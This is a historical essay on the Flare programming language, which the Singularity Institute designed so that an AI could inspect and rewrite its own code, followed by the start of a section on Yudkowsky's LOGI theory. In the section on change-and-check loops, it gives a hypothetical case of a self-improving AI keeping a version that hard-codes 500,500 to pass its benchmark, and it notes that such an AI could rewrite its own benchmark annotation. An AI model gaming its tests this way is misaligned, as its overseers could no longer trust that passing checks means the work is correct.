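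Yudkowsky also challenged Lisp's defenders to add an element to `(plus 2 2)` without breaking it. Matthew Gingell answered with working code that put the word "whatever" in front of the expression. The original still gave 4, because Lisp had made a new, longer list and left the old one unchanged. Running the new list would fail, since "whatever" is not an operation, so the code did not meet the challenge as Yudkowsky seems to have meant it. But Gingell had also asked what "break" meant, which was a good question, because a Lisp programmer can define a new operation that takes a note and an expression, ignores the note and runs the expression. This annotates the expression without breaking anything, but it adds a layer that every program examining the code has to recognize.

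In August, Conley (2001), a newcomer to Lisp, asked the comp.lang.lisp newsgroup in *Representing code as XML* whether Flare might make some AI task much easier than Lisp did. Wade Humeniuk replied that Flare would make it much harder, but gave no argument beyond his annoyance at the idea that Lisp was made of linked lists. Another poster objected that programmers would depend on a special editor when they ought to be able to use any text editor they liked. Flare programmers would indeed depend on a special editor, because Flare generates the text from the tree.

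Kaz Kylheku's criticism was the most careful. He thought Flare's designers had confused a program's structure with its printed form, an objection Yudkowsky had already answered in July. He also suspected that FlareSpeak could be turned into XML but not back again. The conversion was meant to work both ways, since editors had to display any valid FlareCode. His more serious worry was about invalid trees. A `for` loop in C has three parts in its heading, and he asked what would happen if a program that builds code added a fourth. The result would still be a tree, but no C text corresponds to it. Lisp can print any list, even a nonsensical one, so a programmer can read it and find out which procedure produced it.

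Nobody from the institute replied in the thread, and the published design does not solve the problem. The programmer would have to read the raw XML, which FlareSpeak was supposed to make unnecessary. This would matter more for Flare than for most languages, because Flare was intended for an AI that would alter its own code, and its programmers would most need a readable view when the AI had produced something malformed.

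Atkins had raised the deepest problem in April. To reason about its own code, an AI would need descriptions rich and precise enough to compute with, including descriptions of what each part was for. This problem had little to do with XML or Lisp. Nobody knew whether such descriptions were feasible, and she did not see how Flare was a large step toward them. If a programmer annotated a procedure "checks that the account is not overdrawn", Flare would preserve the note and let any program find it, but the AI would still have to understand it. *Goals of Flare* largely concedes this, accepting that most of a program's meaning would remain implicit for any reader except an AI.

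## What Flare was to let an AI do to its own code

When the institute launched Flare in July 2001, Yudkowsky said it would "let the AI introspect and tinker with its own source code" without his researchers first having to become specialists in compilers and interpreters, according to KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001). Flare's extensible trees were the groundwork for this. The institute also planned ways for a program to monitor its own execution, declare conditions that must stay true, and test a change before adopting it.

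### Three kinds of introspection

In *Goals of Flare*, the Singularity Institute wrote that an introspective program should have as much information as possible about its own workings, and should ideally be able to change anything it can inspect. The document divides introspection into reflection on data, self-modification of code and self-examination of a running program.

Reflection would let a program find out anything the interpreter knew, unless there was a security reason against it. A program could list all of an object's properties, separate the object's own from those it inherited, and see the annotations in planes that an ordinary listing leaves out. It could also change what it found. If a variable held the word "arms", one line of code could set the object's "arms" property. The institute wanted a programmer who thinks "do this to every property of the object" to be able to write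 exactly that, whereas a C++ programmer had to write a separate line for each property.

Self-modification had three uses. Code that writes code saves a programmer from maintaining a hundred slightly different fragments by hand. Code that understands code can search a program by meaning. The institute's example was a search for every place where a program takes a number, adds three, multiplies the result by nine and saves it under a property name ending in "_account". This is hard with a text search because programmers can write the same calculation in many ways, but a few lines of Flare could look for its shape in the tree. Code that modifies code, which the institute called "strictly an AI task", makes random or guided changes and tests them against a measure of success.

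Flare was to let a program examine its own state. One thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others) could watch another evaluate an expression step by step and record each intermediate value. Debuggers can usually do this, but ordinary programs can't. The institute wanted this feature to be read-only and accepted that the first interpreter might lack it. The feature would help an AI that was just starting to understand code by showing it what a procedure did as well as how it was written.

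### Change, check and measure

The institute sketched the self-improvement step in a few lines and gave no worked example, so the one below is an invented illustration in a loose version of Flare's notation. The function adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
num total(num n)
        precondition: n >= 1
        postcondition: returned >= n
    var sum = 0
    for$ i in numbers(1, n)
        sum += i
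    return sum
```

The precondition must hold when the function starts and the postcondition when it returns. Suppose the programmer has also declared that the function has no side effects, meaning that it changes nothing outside itself. An annotation called `%test.benchmark` contains one test: for n = 1,000, the answer should be 500,500. The AI would then work as follows:

1. It reads the function's tree and annotations to find out what the function accepts and what it promises.
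2. It changes the FlareCode and keeps the old version in reserve.
3. It runs the new version and discards it if the interpreter reports a broken invariant or an undeclared side effect.
4. It runs the benchmark and keeps the new version if the answer is right and the function is faster.

The table shows what would happen to five possible changes. It counts arithmetic steps on the sum instead of measuring time.

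| Change | Answer for n = 1,000 | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,500 | 1,000 | The version to beat |
| Subtract each number instead of adding it | −500,500 | 1,000 | Breaks the postcondition |
| Also save the answer in a shared variable | 500,500 | 1,000 | Has an undeclared side effect |
| Leave out the last number | 499,500 | 999 | Passes the invariants but fails the benchmark |
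| Return n × (n + 1) / 2 | 500,500 | 3 | Faster and correct, so the AI keeps it |
| Return 500,500 whatever n is | 500,500 | 0 | Faster still, so the AI keeps it instead |

The last version is useless for any other n, but it passes every check. A second test with n = 4 would catch it, since the answer should be 10. The loop can catch only the errors that someone has written a declaration or test to detect.

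### Invariants and their loopholes

Flare took its preconditions and postconditions from Eiffel, a language known for them. Breaking an invariant would always count as a programming error, never as part of a program's normal work, so that programmers could turn off the checks, which take a lot of computing power. An AI would presumably run each candidate piece of code once with the checks on to see whether it was safe, and again with them off to time it.

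The rules on side effects were stricter. According to the Singularity Institute's list of Flare's features, the output of a "pure" function may depend only on its inputs. The function may change only its own local variables, may not read shared data that can change, and may call only other pure functions. A weaker declaration, "const", guarantees only that certain things will not be modified. The interpreter would enforce this by tagging protected values, and the tag would spread to anything a procedure derived from them.

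The institute found it hard to keep these rules strict. Many fast programs store past results to avoid recalculating them, so even a pure function needs some private memory. But a function with private memory could return 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 on successive calls with the same input. The institute concluded that Flare would have to rely on programmers to use this memory properly, and that only a test suite could check whether they had. It also chose not to enforce some of the finer restrictions, because the system was meant to prevent accidental rather than deliberate breakage. That is reasonable for human programmers but riskier for an automatic search, which tries thousands of changes and keeps whatever scores well, including any change that gets through a loophole.

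The feature list also ranks features by level. A language without the Level Zero features would not be Flare, and only advanced interpreters would have the highest-level ones. Preconditions and postconditions are at Level One and control of side effects is at Level Three, so an early interpreter could have run only part of the loop.

*Idioms of Flare* proposes a way to find gaps in the invariants. While a programmer was debugging critical software, the interpreter would occasionally introduce a random mutation into the running program. The programmer would then rewrite the code until an invariant detected the error or, better, until the program repaired the damage itself. *Idioms of Flare* calls the result "armored" code. Software testers had used a related technique, mutation testing, since the 1970s, planting small errors in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

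In the example, a mutation might change the sum for n = 4 from 10 to 9. The postcondition requires only a result of at least 4, so 9 would pass. The programmer could replace it with a complete check, that twice the result equals n × (n + 1). But anyone who can write that check already knows the fast formula, so the AI has nothing left to discover. For sorting, however, a programmer can write a check that the list is in order and contains the same items as before without knowing a fast way to sort. The loop is most useful for problems like this, where an answer is much easier to check than to find.

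### Two-way references and interception

Flare's references were two-way, so a program could follow the link between an employee and his company from either end. The interpreter would keep a list of all references to each object, and a program could look up what depended on an object before changing it.

The list would also make deletion safer. If a C++ program deletes the company, Bob's record may still point to the company's old place in memory, which might now hold something unrelated. In Flare, a programmer would make Bob's reference to the company either "hard" or "soft". Deleting the company would cause an error if the reference was hard, and would empty the reference if it was soft.

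Two-way references also let a program attach an invariant to a reference. *Idioms of Flare* gives the example that the car a reference points to must have fuel. Suppose a driver's record has a reference to a red car, with this condition attached. A blue car in the garage can be empty, because the condition applies only to the driver's current car. If the program switches the driver to the empty blue car, the interpreter reports an error. It must also report an error if another part of the program drains the red car. To do that, the interpreter uses the list to find the references that impose conditions on the car.

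Interception would let one part of a program react whenever another part read or changed a value. An annotation on the value would name a procedure that could watch the operation, alter the value being read or written, or replace the operation. An AI could use this to record every change to a variable without editing the code that made the changes.

But interception would make code harder to understand. In an ordinary language, `sum += i` adds a number, but in Flare it might also run a procedure stored elsewhere, so an AI that read only the function could not be sure what the line did. *Idioms of Flare* warns that programmers must control the feature tightly, and says they can ban it from a project by declaring an invariant for the whole program.

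Interception could also have been very slow. According to the feature list, the interpreter would be brought "to its knees" if it checked for interceptions every time it used any value. The proposed solution was to give each value a table of the procedures that handle it, and swap in a different table only when somebody intercepted the value. A program without interceptions would then run as fast as if the feature did not exist.

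### Situations and Causality

The "Situation" pattern lets procedures share information without passing it along a chain of calls. The Singularity Institute's article on Causality, originally written for a programming journal, traces the idea to a text-based role-playing game. If the procedure that calculates damage had to check for every spell and amulet, it would need rewriting whenever somebody invented a new one. With a Situation, the attack procedure creates a temporary record of the damage, which any procedure that runs during the attack can change. The record disappears when the attack ends. Programmers call this dynamic scoping, and Perl already had a form of it.

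The spells and amulets can still interfere with one another. If a blow does 10 points of damage, a spell adds 5 and armor halves the total, the result is 7.5 when the spell acts first and 10 when the armor does. Programmers can write these effects without knowing about each other's code, but somebody has to decide the order. The pattern also conflicts with the loop's most useful safeguard, since a procedure's result may depend on data outside its inputs. The feature list therefore forbids pure functions from relying on Situations.

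"Causality" uses a Situation to keep calculated results up to date. In the article's example, a window's caption includes an object's value, say 5, which the user can change with a slider. Before computing its caption, the window registers as the "currently computing object". The object that holds the value supplies the text and reports that the text relies on that value, and the system links the value to the window. When the user moves the slider to 7, the slider reports the change. The system then follows the link, marks the caption as out of date and queues it for recalculation. Whoever writes the slider's code does not need to know that the window exists.

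Spreadsheets update their cells in a similar way, but a spreadsheet formula names the cells it depends on, while causality detects the links as the calculation runs. In C++, programmers had to report each use and change of a value themselves, whereas Flare's interceptions could report both automatically. The article's author had used the pattern in working C++ programs, which makes it one of the better-tested ideas in Flare. Popular user-interface libraries such as Knockout and Vue later used much the same technique.

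The article also describes a version that copies changes instead of recalculating. Suppose list A is [1, 4, 6] and each item in list B is one greater, so B is [2, 5, 7]. If a program moves A's third item to second place, the system can make the same move in B, which gives [1, 6, 4] and [2, 7, 5]. For lists this short, the bookkeeping takes more work than it saves. The author found the method extraordinarily difficult for anything more complicated than lists, and wrote that he would not do the most intricate case again.

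An AI that rewrites itself while running faces this problem with its own code, because one change can affect many other parts. The institute conceded that in some cases the consequences would be so hard to trace that modification at run time would be impossible. In its notes on Flare's elements, it added that a change to the class hierarchy might require the interpreter to halt every other thread. A seed AI would then have to pause most of its thinking while it made this kind of basic change to itself.

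### Calls that form a tree

In most languages, a procedure that calls another waits for the answer before continuing, so the unfinished calls form a stack, with the latest on top. In Flare, a procedure could make several calls at once, so the calls would form a tree. An ordinary `for` loop would let the interpreter handle all the items at the same time, and a programmer who needed them in order would write `for$`.

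The distinction matters in the example function because all its additions change the same variable, `sum`. With a plain `for`, two additions could read the value 3 at the same moment. If one then added 3 and the other added 4, `sum` would end up as 6 or 7 instead of 10. *Idioms of Flare* suggests that early interpreters should detect such collisions and report an error, without trying to resolve them. This would protect the result, but programmers would still have to notice every loop in which order matters. That makes parallel execution an odd default for a language meant to let people write down a procedure as they thought of it.

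Few computers had more than one processor in 2001. On an ordinary machine, the main benefit would be that the interpreter could start on the next item while one waited for a disk or a network. The institute was designing for later hardware. *Idioms of Flare* gives a hypothetical example in which 256 cheap 500-megahertz processors run a program sixteen times as fast as one 4-gigahertz processor, half the speedup their combined clock speed would allow.

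Many programs would fall far short of that. If 5 percent of a program's work has to happen in order, 256 processors run it about 19 times as fast as one does. The 4-gigahertz processor is eight times as fast as each cheap one, so the 256 together would be only about 2.3 times as fast as it is. Parallelism by default would help a programmer use the processors, but steps that depend on each other would still have to run in order. The institute acknowledged a similar limit for AI, writing that language support was necessary but not sufficient.

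### The cost of slowness

Everything described so far would make Flare slow. *Goals of Flare* argues that scaling matters more than efficiency. A program that needs three times as many operations as it should will run well enough on a later machine, or on more machines, provided it can use the additional hardware. The institute was therefore willing to accept one-time overhead, which it wrote as O(C), and constant-factor slowdowns, which it wrote as O(N).

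The second label is wrong. In this notation, N is the size of the problem, and O(N) means that the cost grows no faster than in proportion to N. Constant factors don't appear at all, so N steps and 3N steps are both O(N). Adding an O(N) cost to a small operation is much worse than tripling its cost. Take a program that looks up each of N items once, at one step per lookup:

| Items | Steps originally | Everything three times slower | Each lookup scans all the items |
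|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 million | 3 million | 1 trillion |

The middle case shows the kind of slowness the institute meant to accept. The last column shows what happens if each lookup takes O(N) time, which ruins scaling. Elsewhere in the document, the institute uses the notation correctly, saying that each basic action should take constant time if possible, or time proportional to N only if it does N things. The argument still holds with the label corrected. A language may multiply a program's running time by a fixed amount, but it must not make that time grow faster as the problem gets bigger.

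The institute's example was the list of references to each object. It proposed a two-way linked list, in which every reference stores the locations of the references before and after it. To delete the middle one of three references, the interpreter links the other two to each other. This takes the same few steps whether the list has ten references or a million. The institute admitted that an ordinary array would be simpler and at least as fast for ten references, but it accepted higher memory use and some extra work in small cases so that large ones remained possible.

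This trade-off makes sense on one processor but works less well with parallelism by default, because two threads must not change the same part of a list at once. Some objects, such as the description of what a number is, have references from all over the program, and threads creating or deleting those references would have to wait for each other. The feature list rejects locking only the neighboring references, which would take four locks for each deletion, and suggests that the interpreter might not track references to such objects at all. References to the objects that most of the program depends on would then no longer be two-way.

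A constant slowdown also matters more to a seed AI than the argument implies. In her July reply to Yudkowsky, Samantha Atkins had objected that an AI could not spare the computing time. An AI that can test 1,000 changes a day in a fast language, for example, could test only 100 in an interpreter ten times slower. If hardware doubles in speed every eighteen months, making up the difference takes about five years, as long as the whole project was meant to take under the institute's more hopeful plans. Slowness would have been acceptable for early experiments, when the researchers' time was the main constraint, but much less so for a long automatic search.

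### What the language could contribute

*Goals of Flare* puts "nine-tenths, maybe ninety-seven hundredths" of the problem of self-improving AI in cognitive science, and the institute did not claim that Flare would solve that part. If these guesses were right and the project needed 100 years of work, even a perfect language would save only three to ten of them.

The institute thought the language mattered most early in an AI's development, when an AI with very little intelligence would need code that was as easy as possible to read and alter. A capable AI could do without a convenient language, because it could learn to read machine code, change it and check the result. The argument is sensible, but it applies to any language that makes programs available as data, and *Goals of Flare* calls Lisp the best reflective language of all. John Koza had been evolving Lisp programs since around 1990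 by changing their trees at random and keeping those that scored well on a test. Flare would have saved work by adding standard places for invariants, tests and notes.

Flare was also less convenient than Lisp for assembling code. Lisp had offered ready-made tools for this for decades. In the newsgroup thread that Conley started, Kaz Kylheku asked how a FlareSpeak function could take another one apart and build a new function from the pieces. The feature list has a partial answer. A programmer could put an expression such as a + b in backquotes to get a piece of FlareCode that a program could pass around, but joining a piece such as "2" to an incomplete one such as "+ 3" is listed only at Level Eight.

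The loop would also need a source of good changes. Suppose the example function has fifteen elements and the AI can replace each with any of twenty others. There are 300 ways to change one element and 42,000 ways to change two, which a computer could test quickly. There are about 3 × 10¹⁶ ways to change ten, and testing them at a million a second would take nearly a thousand years. Replacing the function's loop with the formula n × (n + 1) / 2 means changing most of the function at once. The AI could not reach the formula through a series of small improvements either, because nearly all the half-changed versions give wrong answers. It would have to understand that the function adds up a regular series and know something about such series.

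Annotations could provide some of this understanding if somebody wrote them. The institute hoped that programs would also annotate their own code and gradually build up knowledge of how it worked, but an AI that does not yet understand a function cannot write a useful explanation of it. A note can also be wrong, or become wrong when the code changes, and the interpreter can't check a description of what a function is for the way it can check an invariant.

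Finally, the benchmark has to measure the right thing. This is fairly easy for a function that adds numbers, because there is a correct answer and the AI can test it on many values of n. It is much harder for the parts of a mind that a seed AI would most need to improve, such as the procedure that decides which idea to pursue next. Nobody has a list of correct answers for that, and a bad decision may not show until much later. A benchmark based on speed would favor procedures that gave up early.

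The AI might also change the benchmark. Flare stored it as an annotation in the same tree as the code. Planes protected modules from accidental interference by each other, but a program could still write to another module's plane by naming it. A Flare program with full access to its own tree could therefore cheat, as Eurisko's heuristics had, by rewriting `%test.benchmark`.

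## The Flare project from launch to cancellation

In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky hoped to release Flare Zero, the first of three versions of the language, within about a year, which would have meant early 2001. In June 2001, he told SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism and superhuman AI, that Flare "hasn't been written up yet".

### A warning about the work involved

In April, Matthew Gingell had told Yudkowsky that he was underestimating the enormous task of specifying a language that was more than a toy, let alone one that improved on the best existing languages. Yudkowsky replied that specifying the language would take a small fragment of the cognitive science needed to specify a real AI, namely an account of how people mentally attach notes to things. He had also gone through several lists of the best modern languages, looking for features to borrow, and believed he had found useful design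 patterns that none of them offered.

This reply concerned the designer's knowledge and did not address Gingell's warning about labor. Even a designer with the right theory of annotation has to decide how each feature interacts with every other. Ten features make 45 pairs, and Flare was to have far more than ten. For example, a Flare procedure declared "const" could not modify the objects it received. But Flare's references were two-way, so creating a reference to an object added an entry to the interpreter's list of references to that object. The institute had to rule that this did not count as a modification.

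Yudkowsky also wrote that picturing Flare had already led him to write "seriously different (and better)" Python programs. The one that maintained his web pages read fragments of Python code from an XML file and organized them by their attributes. He could not use the debugger on those fragments, but he said the more modular design still let him program faster. This was one programmer's impression of his own speed, and the example suggests that some of the benefit came from a way of designing programs that Python already allowed.

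Gingell was judging from his general knowledge of languages, since Yudkowsky had published no specification and Gingell had not seen the notes. Yudkowsky asked Gingell to stop "bugging" him and complained that requests for other documents were partly why Flare had not reached the top of his to-do list. Three days later, Samantha Atkins replied by asking Yudkowsky to publish his design patterns. She suggested that if he had no time, some of the list's members could buy him dinners and write the patterns down for him.

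### From proposal to launch in eight days

In *PROJ*, a message of 16 July, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first technical documents but stressed that the project had not started and might not start for a while. It had no funding. A programmer in Atlanta, where Yudkowsky lived, was interested in leading it as a part-time volunteer. Yudkowsky also invited other candidates who wanted to be "the Larry Wall of Flare", a reference to the creator of Perl. He considered living in Atlanta a significant advantage because he would probably have less to write down before handing the project over if he could meet the leader in person.

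The project registered with SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software, on 20 July. By 24 July the institute's board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin to lead the project, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Fwd*, had announced the formal launch, which Timelines Wiki dates to 23 July. Myshkin was probably the volunteer from Atlanta, though neither message identifies him as such. When he accepted the role, he acknowledged how hard it is to get a new language adopted and hoped that Flare would speed up the institute's work on AI.

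The Singularity Institute (2001) stated on the project's home page that Myshkin answered only to the board. The Flare Project's site listed a team of five. Myshkin managed the project, Yudkowsky was in charge of the architecture and specifications, Mike Li was the senior architect, and Richard Walker and Michael Baj were the software engineers.

As a member of the institute's staff, then, Yudkowsky had no formal power over the project, but in practice he was responsible for defining the language. The long list of Flare's features is marked "Not written by Dmitriy Myshkin" and refers to programs that only Yudkowsky had written.

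Myshkin appears in it once, with a ruling on adding text to numbers. If x holds the number 2 and a program adds the text "4" to it, some languages convert the text to a number and get 6. Myshkin wanted Flare to reject the addition, because the same line of code would fail if the text were "four", and a programmer might not expect the line's behavior to depend on what the text contained.

The institute released Flare under the Python 2.2 license, with the names changed. This license met the usual definition of open source and let programmers combine Flare with software under the GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. It was much looser than the "patentleft" license Yudkowsky had proposed for his AI software in the original plan, because it did not require anyone to give others access to patented ideas.

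The team was still working on the design and hoped to write its first line of code in late August. The institute already thought Flare would probably not have a production-quality version by the time work on the AI began. In that case, the researchers would "probably be forced to write pseudo-Flare programs in Python", at least for the prototype, and switch to Flare as soon as they could. Yudkowsky's web-page program gives some idea of what pseudo-Flare might have looked like. With this fallback, the AI project did not have to wait for Flare, so nobody urgently needed the language.

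### Ten levels of Flare

The list of features shows how much the five people had taken on. The Singularity Institute sorted the features into levels, which were unrelated to the Flare Zero, One and Two of 1999. An interpreter at a given level had to include every feature up to that level and run every program that used only those features. The table gives examples, two of which belong to the editing software rather than the language.

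| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Zero | Two-way references, metadata that depends on an element's place in the tree |
| One | Planes, FlareSpeak, pieces of code that a program can pass around |
| Two | Arrays of a fixed size, the distinction between hard and soft references |
| Three | Interceptions, control of side effects, comments with a date and an author |
| Four | Causality, a check on which level a program needs |
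| Five | Automatic removal of unused objects that refer to one another in a circle, a choice of display styles in the editor |
| Six | An editor that keeps FlareSpeak and FlareCode matched as the programmer types |
| Seven | Running start-up actions of equal priority at the same time |
| Eight | Spoken comments that the software transcribes |
| Nine | A modified version of Flare as complex as "a small embedded AI" |

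Level Nine was an extreme example that the team had not scheduled. The institute expected programmers to adapt Flare because it would be so easy to extend, and wanted each adaptation to have a level showing how far it departed from the standard. A program written for a Level Nine adaptation would have almost no chance of running anywhere else. The levels were a sensible precaution against the language splitting into incompatible dialects, although the tool for checking a program's level came only at Level Four.

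The levels also let the team begin with a small language. A Level One interpreter would still have been substantial work, because its designers had to allow for the higher levels. Interception, for instance, changes what happens when a program reads a value, and other planned features would change the same operation. If an interpreter has ten such features, each on or off, and programmers write a separate routine for every combination, they need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of each operation. The institute proposed writing one routine for each feature alone and a general one that checks for all ten, which makes twelve with the plain version. Any value with two or more of the features has to use the general routine, which is slower.

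In an update dated 20 August 2001, shortly before coding was due to begin, the institute assumed that the interpreter would be written in C++, which the prospective leader had favored in July over Perl and Java. The institute also decided how Flare would evaluate an expression such as `a + b` when a and b are of different types. Every type has a numerical priority, and the interpreter first has the operand with the higher priority do the addition. If that fails, it tries the other operand, and if both fail, so does the expression. The institute also worked out that priorities between −100,000 and 100,000 could be multiplied by 10,000 and stored as 32-bit integers.

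The level of detail was very uneven. The document specifies that programmers may use italics in comments, but Yudkowsky was still unsure whether all of a program's threads should have a common parent. Several passages end with a promise to write more. Causality, described as one of Flare's most important features, needed another paper to explain how it would work when several threads ran at once, and Yudkowsky had never built a multithreaded version. A programmer who wanted to start on the interpreter in late August would have had to ask him many questions first.

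### What the project produced

The project's site offered eight documents: two overviews, the goals, the idioms, the list of features, and pages on FlareSpeak, expressions and elements. SourceForge's *Flare Programming Language* (2001) describes Flare as "a powerful new programming language", which could have led a visitor to think that it already existed, but the page mentions no release. The project's own documents show no sign of a working interpreter or of a complete program run in Flare. Flare therefore appears to have had no public implementation, though the team may have written some code that it never released.

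Volunteers were also scarce. The Flare team page has only the five names, one of them Yudkowsky's own.

Timelines Wiki records that the institute obtained the domain name flare.org on 21 December 2001, and the project's site credits a company called ePoet.com with donating it. The institute had evidently not given up on Flare after five months, though a donated domain is little evidence that anybody was still programming.

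### The cancellation

According to Timelines Wiki, Flare was "officially canceled" in 2003, with no month given. The year is plausible, but it rests on a single page on the SL4 list's wiki dated September 2007, four years later. No record of the reason appears to have survived, so any explanation has to be inferred from the project's circumstances.

The most likely explanation is that the specification depended on Yudkowsky, and he had moved on to something else. Much of what the other four needed was in his notes, his memory and some old C++ code he had not yet posted. In April 2002 he circulated LOGI, which was far longer and more demanding than anything on the Flare site. It was also closer to the institute's purpose, since the institute estimated that cognitive science made up at least nine-tenths of the problem.

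Lack of money and staff probably contributed to Flare's cancellation. The project began without funding, under a leader who had been expected to work on it part-time, and the institute remained short of money. The institute also had no AI project under way that needed a new language. In April 2003, according to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. This suggests that work on programming the AI, which Brian Atkins had expected to start in Python in late 2001, had not got far.

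The Flare team appears to have stopped before it could learn whether an interpreter would be too slow or too confusing to use. The project's failure is therefore weaker evidence about annotative programming than it might seem.

### What other programmers made of it

The first reviewers of the documents were the Lisp programmers who answered Conley in August 2001. They could read the website but had no software to run. Coby Beck wrote that he had glanced through the site and seen nothing that Common Lisp did not already do well, and Kaz Kylheku described his look at FlareSpeak as superficial. Another poster joked that an annotation was what everyone else called a comment, but Flare programs could read annotations and act on them.

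Erik Naggum's reply dealt less with Flare's details. He estimated that people had invented tens or even hundreds of thousands of languages that added one small feature to an existing one, usually because they didn't know Lisp. He advised Conley to learn Common Lisp first and look at Flare again if it matured over a few years. If Flare failed, Conley would have lost nothing. Naggum was right about the outcome, but he would have been right about nearly any new language, since most disappear whatever their merits.

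The connection with the Singularity Institute did not help Flare's reception. One poster found the institute's site weird "beyond what's normally tolerated outside of the asylum". Conley preferred to call the institute "absurdly ambitious, perhaps", and thought it had many fertile ideas. But about a day after asking his question, he had concluded that Flare was "demonstrably not one of them". Nobody had demonstrated this, because there was no Flare program to compare with a Lisp one. Still, Conley was the kind of curious newcomer an open-source project needs, and the published documents contained nothing he could use to answer the critics.

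An undated entry on the Tcl Wiki, a site for users of the Tcl language, says that Flare "never got any love from anyone, and then it died". The entry links to Conley's thread, so it probably repeats the Lisp programmers' opinion.

A more useful assessment came years later from a programmer who had written a compiler for the language used in MOO, the system from which Flare's designers knew parenting. The programmer liked some of the features, including parenting, but found a catalog of proposals with no clear account of how they fitted together. In the programmer's view, too much of the documentation was about how good Flare would be, and it contained few programs that would make someone with a particular problem want to use the language. The programmer already knew that Flare had failed, and attributed most of the bad impression to hindsight.

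That concession was too generous, because a reader in 2001 could have made the same complaint. The Singularity Institute opened its statement of goals with the heading "Earth needs Flare" and expected the language to solve problems that no other could realistically solve. Even without an interpreter, it could have published one such problem with a Flare solution next to the best attempt in Lisp or Python. That would have given Gingell and the newsgroup something definite to argue about.

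## LOGI: code, senses and concepts

While Flare was still officially under way, Yudkowsky finished a long draft about the mind that the language was meant to serve. He told the SL4 list about it on 7 April 2002, before announcing it anywhere else, and wrote that he should probably wait for readers' reactions before adding anything. In *PAPER*, a message of 21 April, Yudkowsky (2002) presented it to the Extropians list as a chapter for "Real AI", a collection that AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing.

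The collection came out in 2007 under another title, *Artificial General Intelligence*, so the theory was five years old when it reached print. The abstract of the printed chapter, *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), is almost the same as the draft's. The book's editors admitted that some chapters came close to pure theory. They had chosen those chapters because the ideas seemed likely to lead to technical details in the medium term or resembled details of other authors' designs. That description fits LOGI, which presents no program or experiment of its own.

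### A mind with many parts

LOGI starts from evolutionary psychology. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of that field, argued in 1992 that evolution has no special tendency to build organisms on simple, general principles. A body consists of very different organs that work because of how they fit together. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) applied this to the mind, calling intelligence a "supersystem" whose subsystems specialize in internal jobs as well as outside tasks such as recognizing faces. He used the heart as a comparison. It supplies the other organs with oxygen, so removing it stops everything else from working rather than leaving a less efficient human.

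Yudkowsky also used evolution to argue that AI researchers should study the design all humans share and ignore the differences between people. Suppose an eye needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and only 20 percent of the population has each one. One individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Natural selection can't build a complex organ when so few individuals have all the genes for it, so nearly every member of a species must have them. If the same is true of the brain systems that produce thought, whatever makes one person slightly smarter than another is a small variation on a large shared design.

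He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that a single principle, such as logic or parallelism, would explain intelligence as a few equations explain the motion of the planets. Researchers tested one principle at a time and discarded it when the results disappointed them. He thought this was partly why hardly anyone had reused Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics, even to tune the settings of other programs. The tools that did spread, such as search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms, were those a programmer could use without first building a memory or a visual system.

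The evolutionary argument is stronger for brains than for machines. Evolution can't plan and must build from parts that were already useful for something else, so it would produce a patchwork whether or not intelligence requires one. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, calling evolution a useful inspiration but a dangerous template. He also conceded that the failure of AI without senses proved little by itself, since AI without legs had failed too. His case for the supersystem therefore depends on what he thought each subsystem contributes.

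### The missing levels

Yudkowsky thought AI's most damaging mistake was "implementing a process too close to the token level". A token is a bare label in a program, such as `hamburger`. A semantic network, a standard tool of symbolic AI, consists only of such labels and the links between them, so its symbols are ungrounded in the sense of his 1998 plan. If someone replaced every label with a random code such as G0025, nobody could tell which had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". The programmer has copied the words of a thought but left out the senses and experiences that gave them meaning.

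He illustrated the mistake with arithmetic. Suppose engineers who did not know how a processor adds tried to build addition by recording facts such as 21 + 16 = 37. For 32-digit binary numbers, they would need about 18 billion billion entries. A real processor works one level down, on the digits. In each of the 32 columns, it adds two digits and the carry from the previous column, which gives only eight possible cases. In Yudkowsky's parody, the engineers launch internet projects to collect facts about addition, philosophers debate what "thirty-seven" refers to, and futurists blame the whole failure on slow computers.

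He admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair. It shows what a missing level would look like, but addition follows a compact rule, and common sense may not. His best evidence that common sense sometimes does is an example about movement. If X and Y are both traveling from A to B and X passes Y, then X is closer to B. A program that reasons with explicit rules needs a statement for this and for many similar facts, while a mind that can picture the route can see the answer. Picturing works well for routes, but it is much less clear that it works for promises or prices.

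Yudkowsky considered building in what an AI should learn to be the second-worst error. The human visual system has built-in ways of detecting edges, shading and motion, but no built-in description of butterflies. People form that category from butterflies they have seen, and they keep the memories, the typical examples and the links to related ideas such as fluttering. A hand-written butterfly concept would lack most of these. He called the result "isolation" when the AI lacked the neighboring concepts it would have learned along the way, and "opacity" when it could not take the concept apart and change it.

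### The five levels

LOGI's remedy was to build each level separately. The levels were modeled on those of the human body, in which atoms make up molecules, and so on through proteins, cells, tissues and organs. Yudkowsky did not expect the higher levels to emerge automatically from the lowest one. Each level had its own features, which evolution had to select in humans and somebody would have to design for an AI.

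| Level | Where its content comes from | What it supplies to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programmers write it | The machinery on which the senses run |
| Sensory modalities | Programmers design them | Organized perceptions, and a space in which to form images |
| Concepts | The AI learns them | Reusable building blocks |
| Thoughts | The AI invents them for the moment | Single steps that change a mental image |
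| Deliberation | The AI links thoughts together | Plans, predictions and designs, since no level lies above |

The boundaries between levels are loose. A memory system is not a sense, for example, but Yudkowsky placed it at the level of the senses because it is also a major built-in part of the mind. He warned that an AI would not become intelligent just by having five layers. It would also need the right senses, concepts and thoughts, and the table alone does not help anyone find them.

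### What belongs in the code

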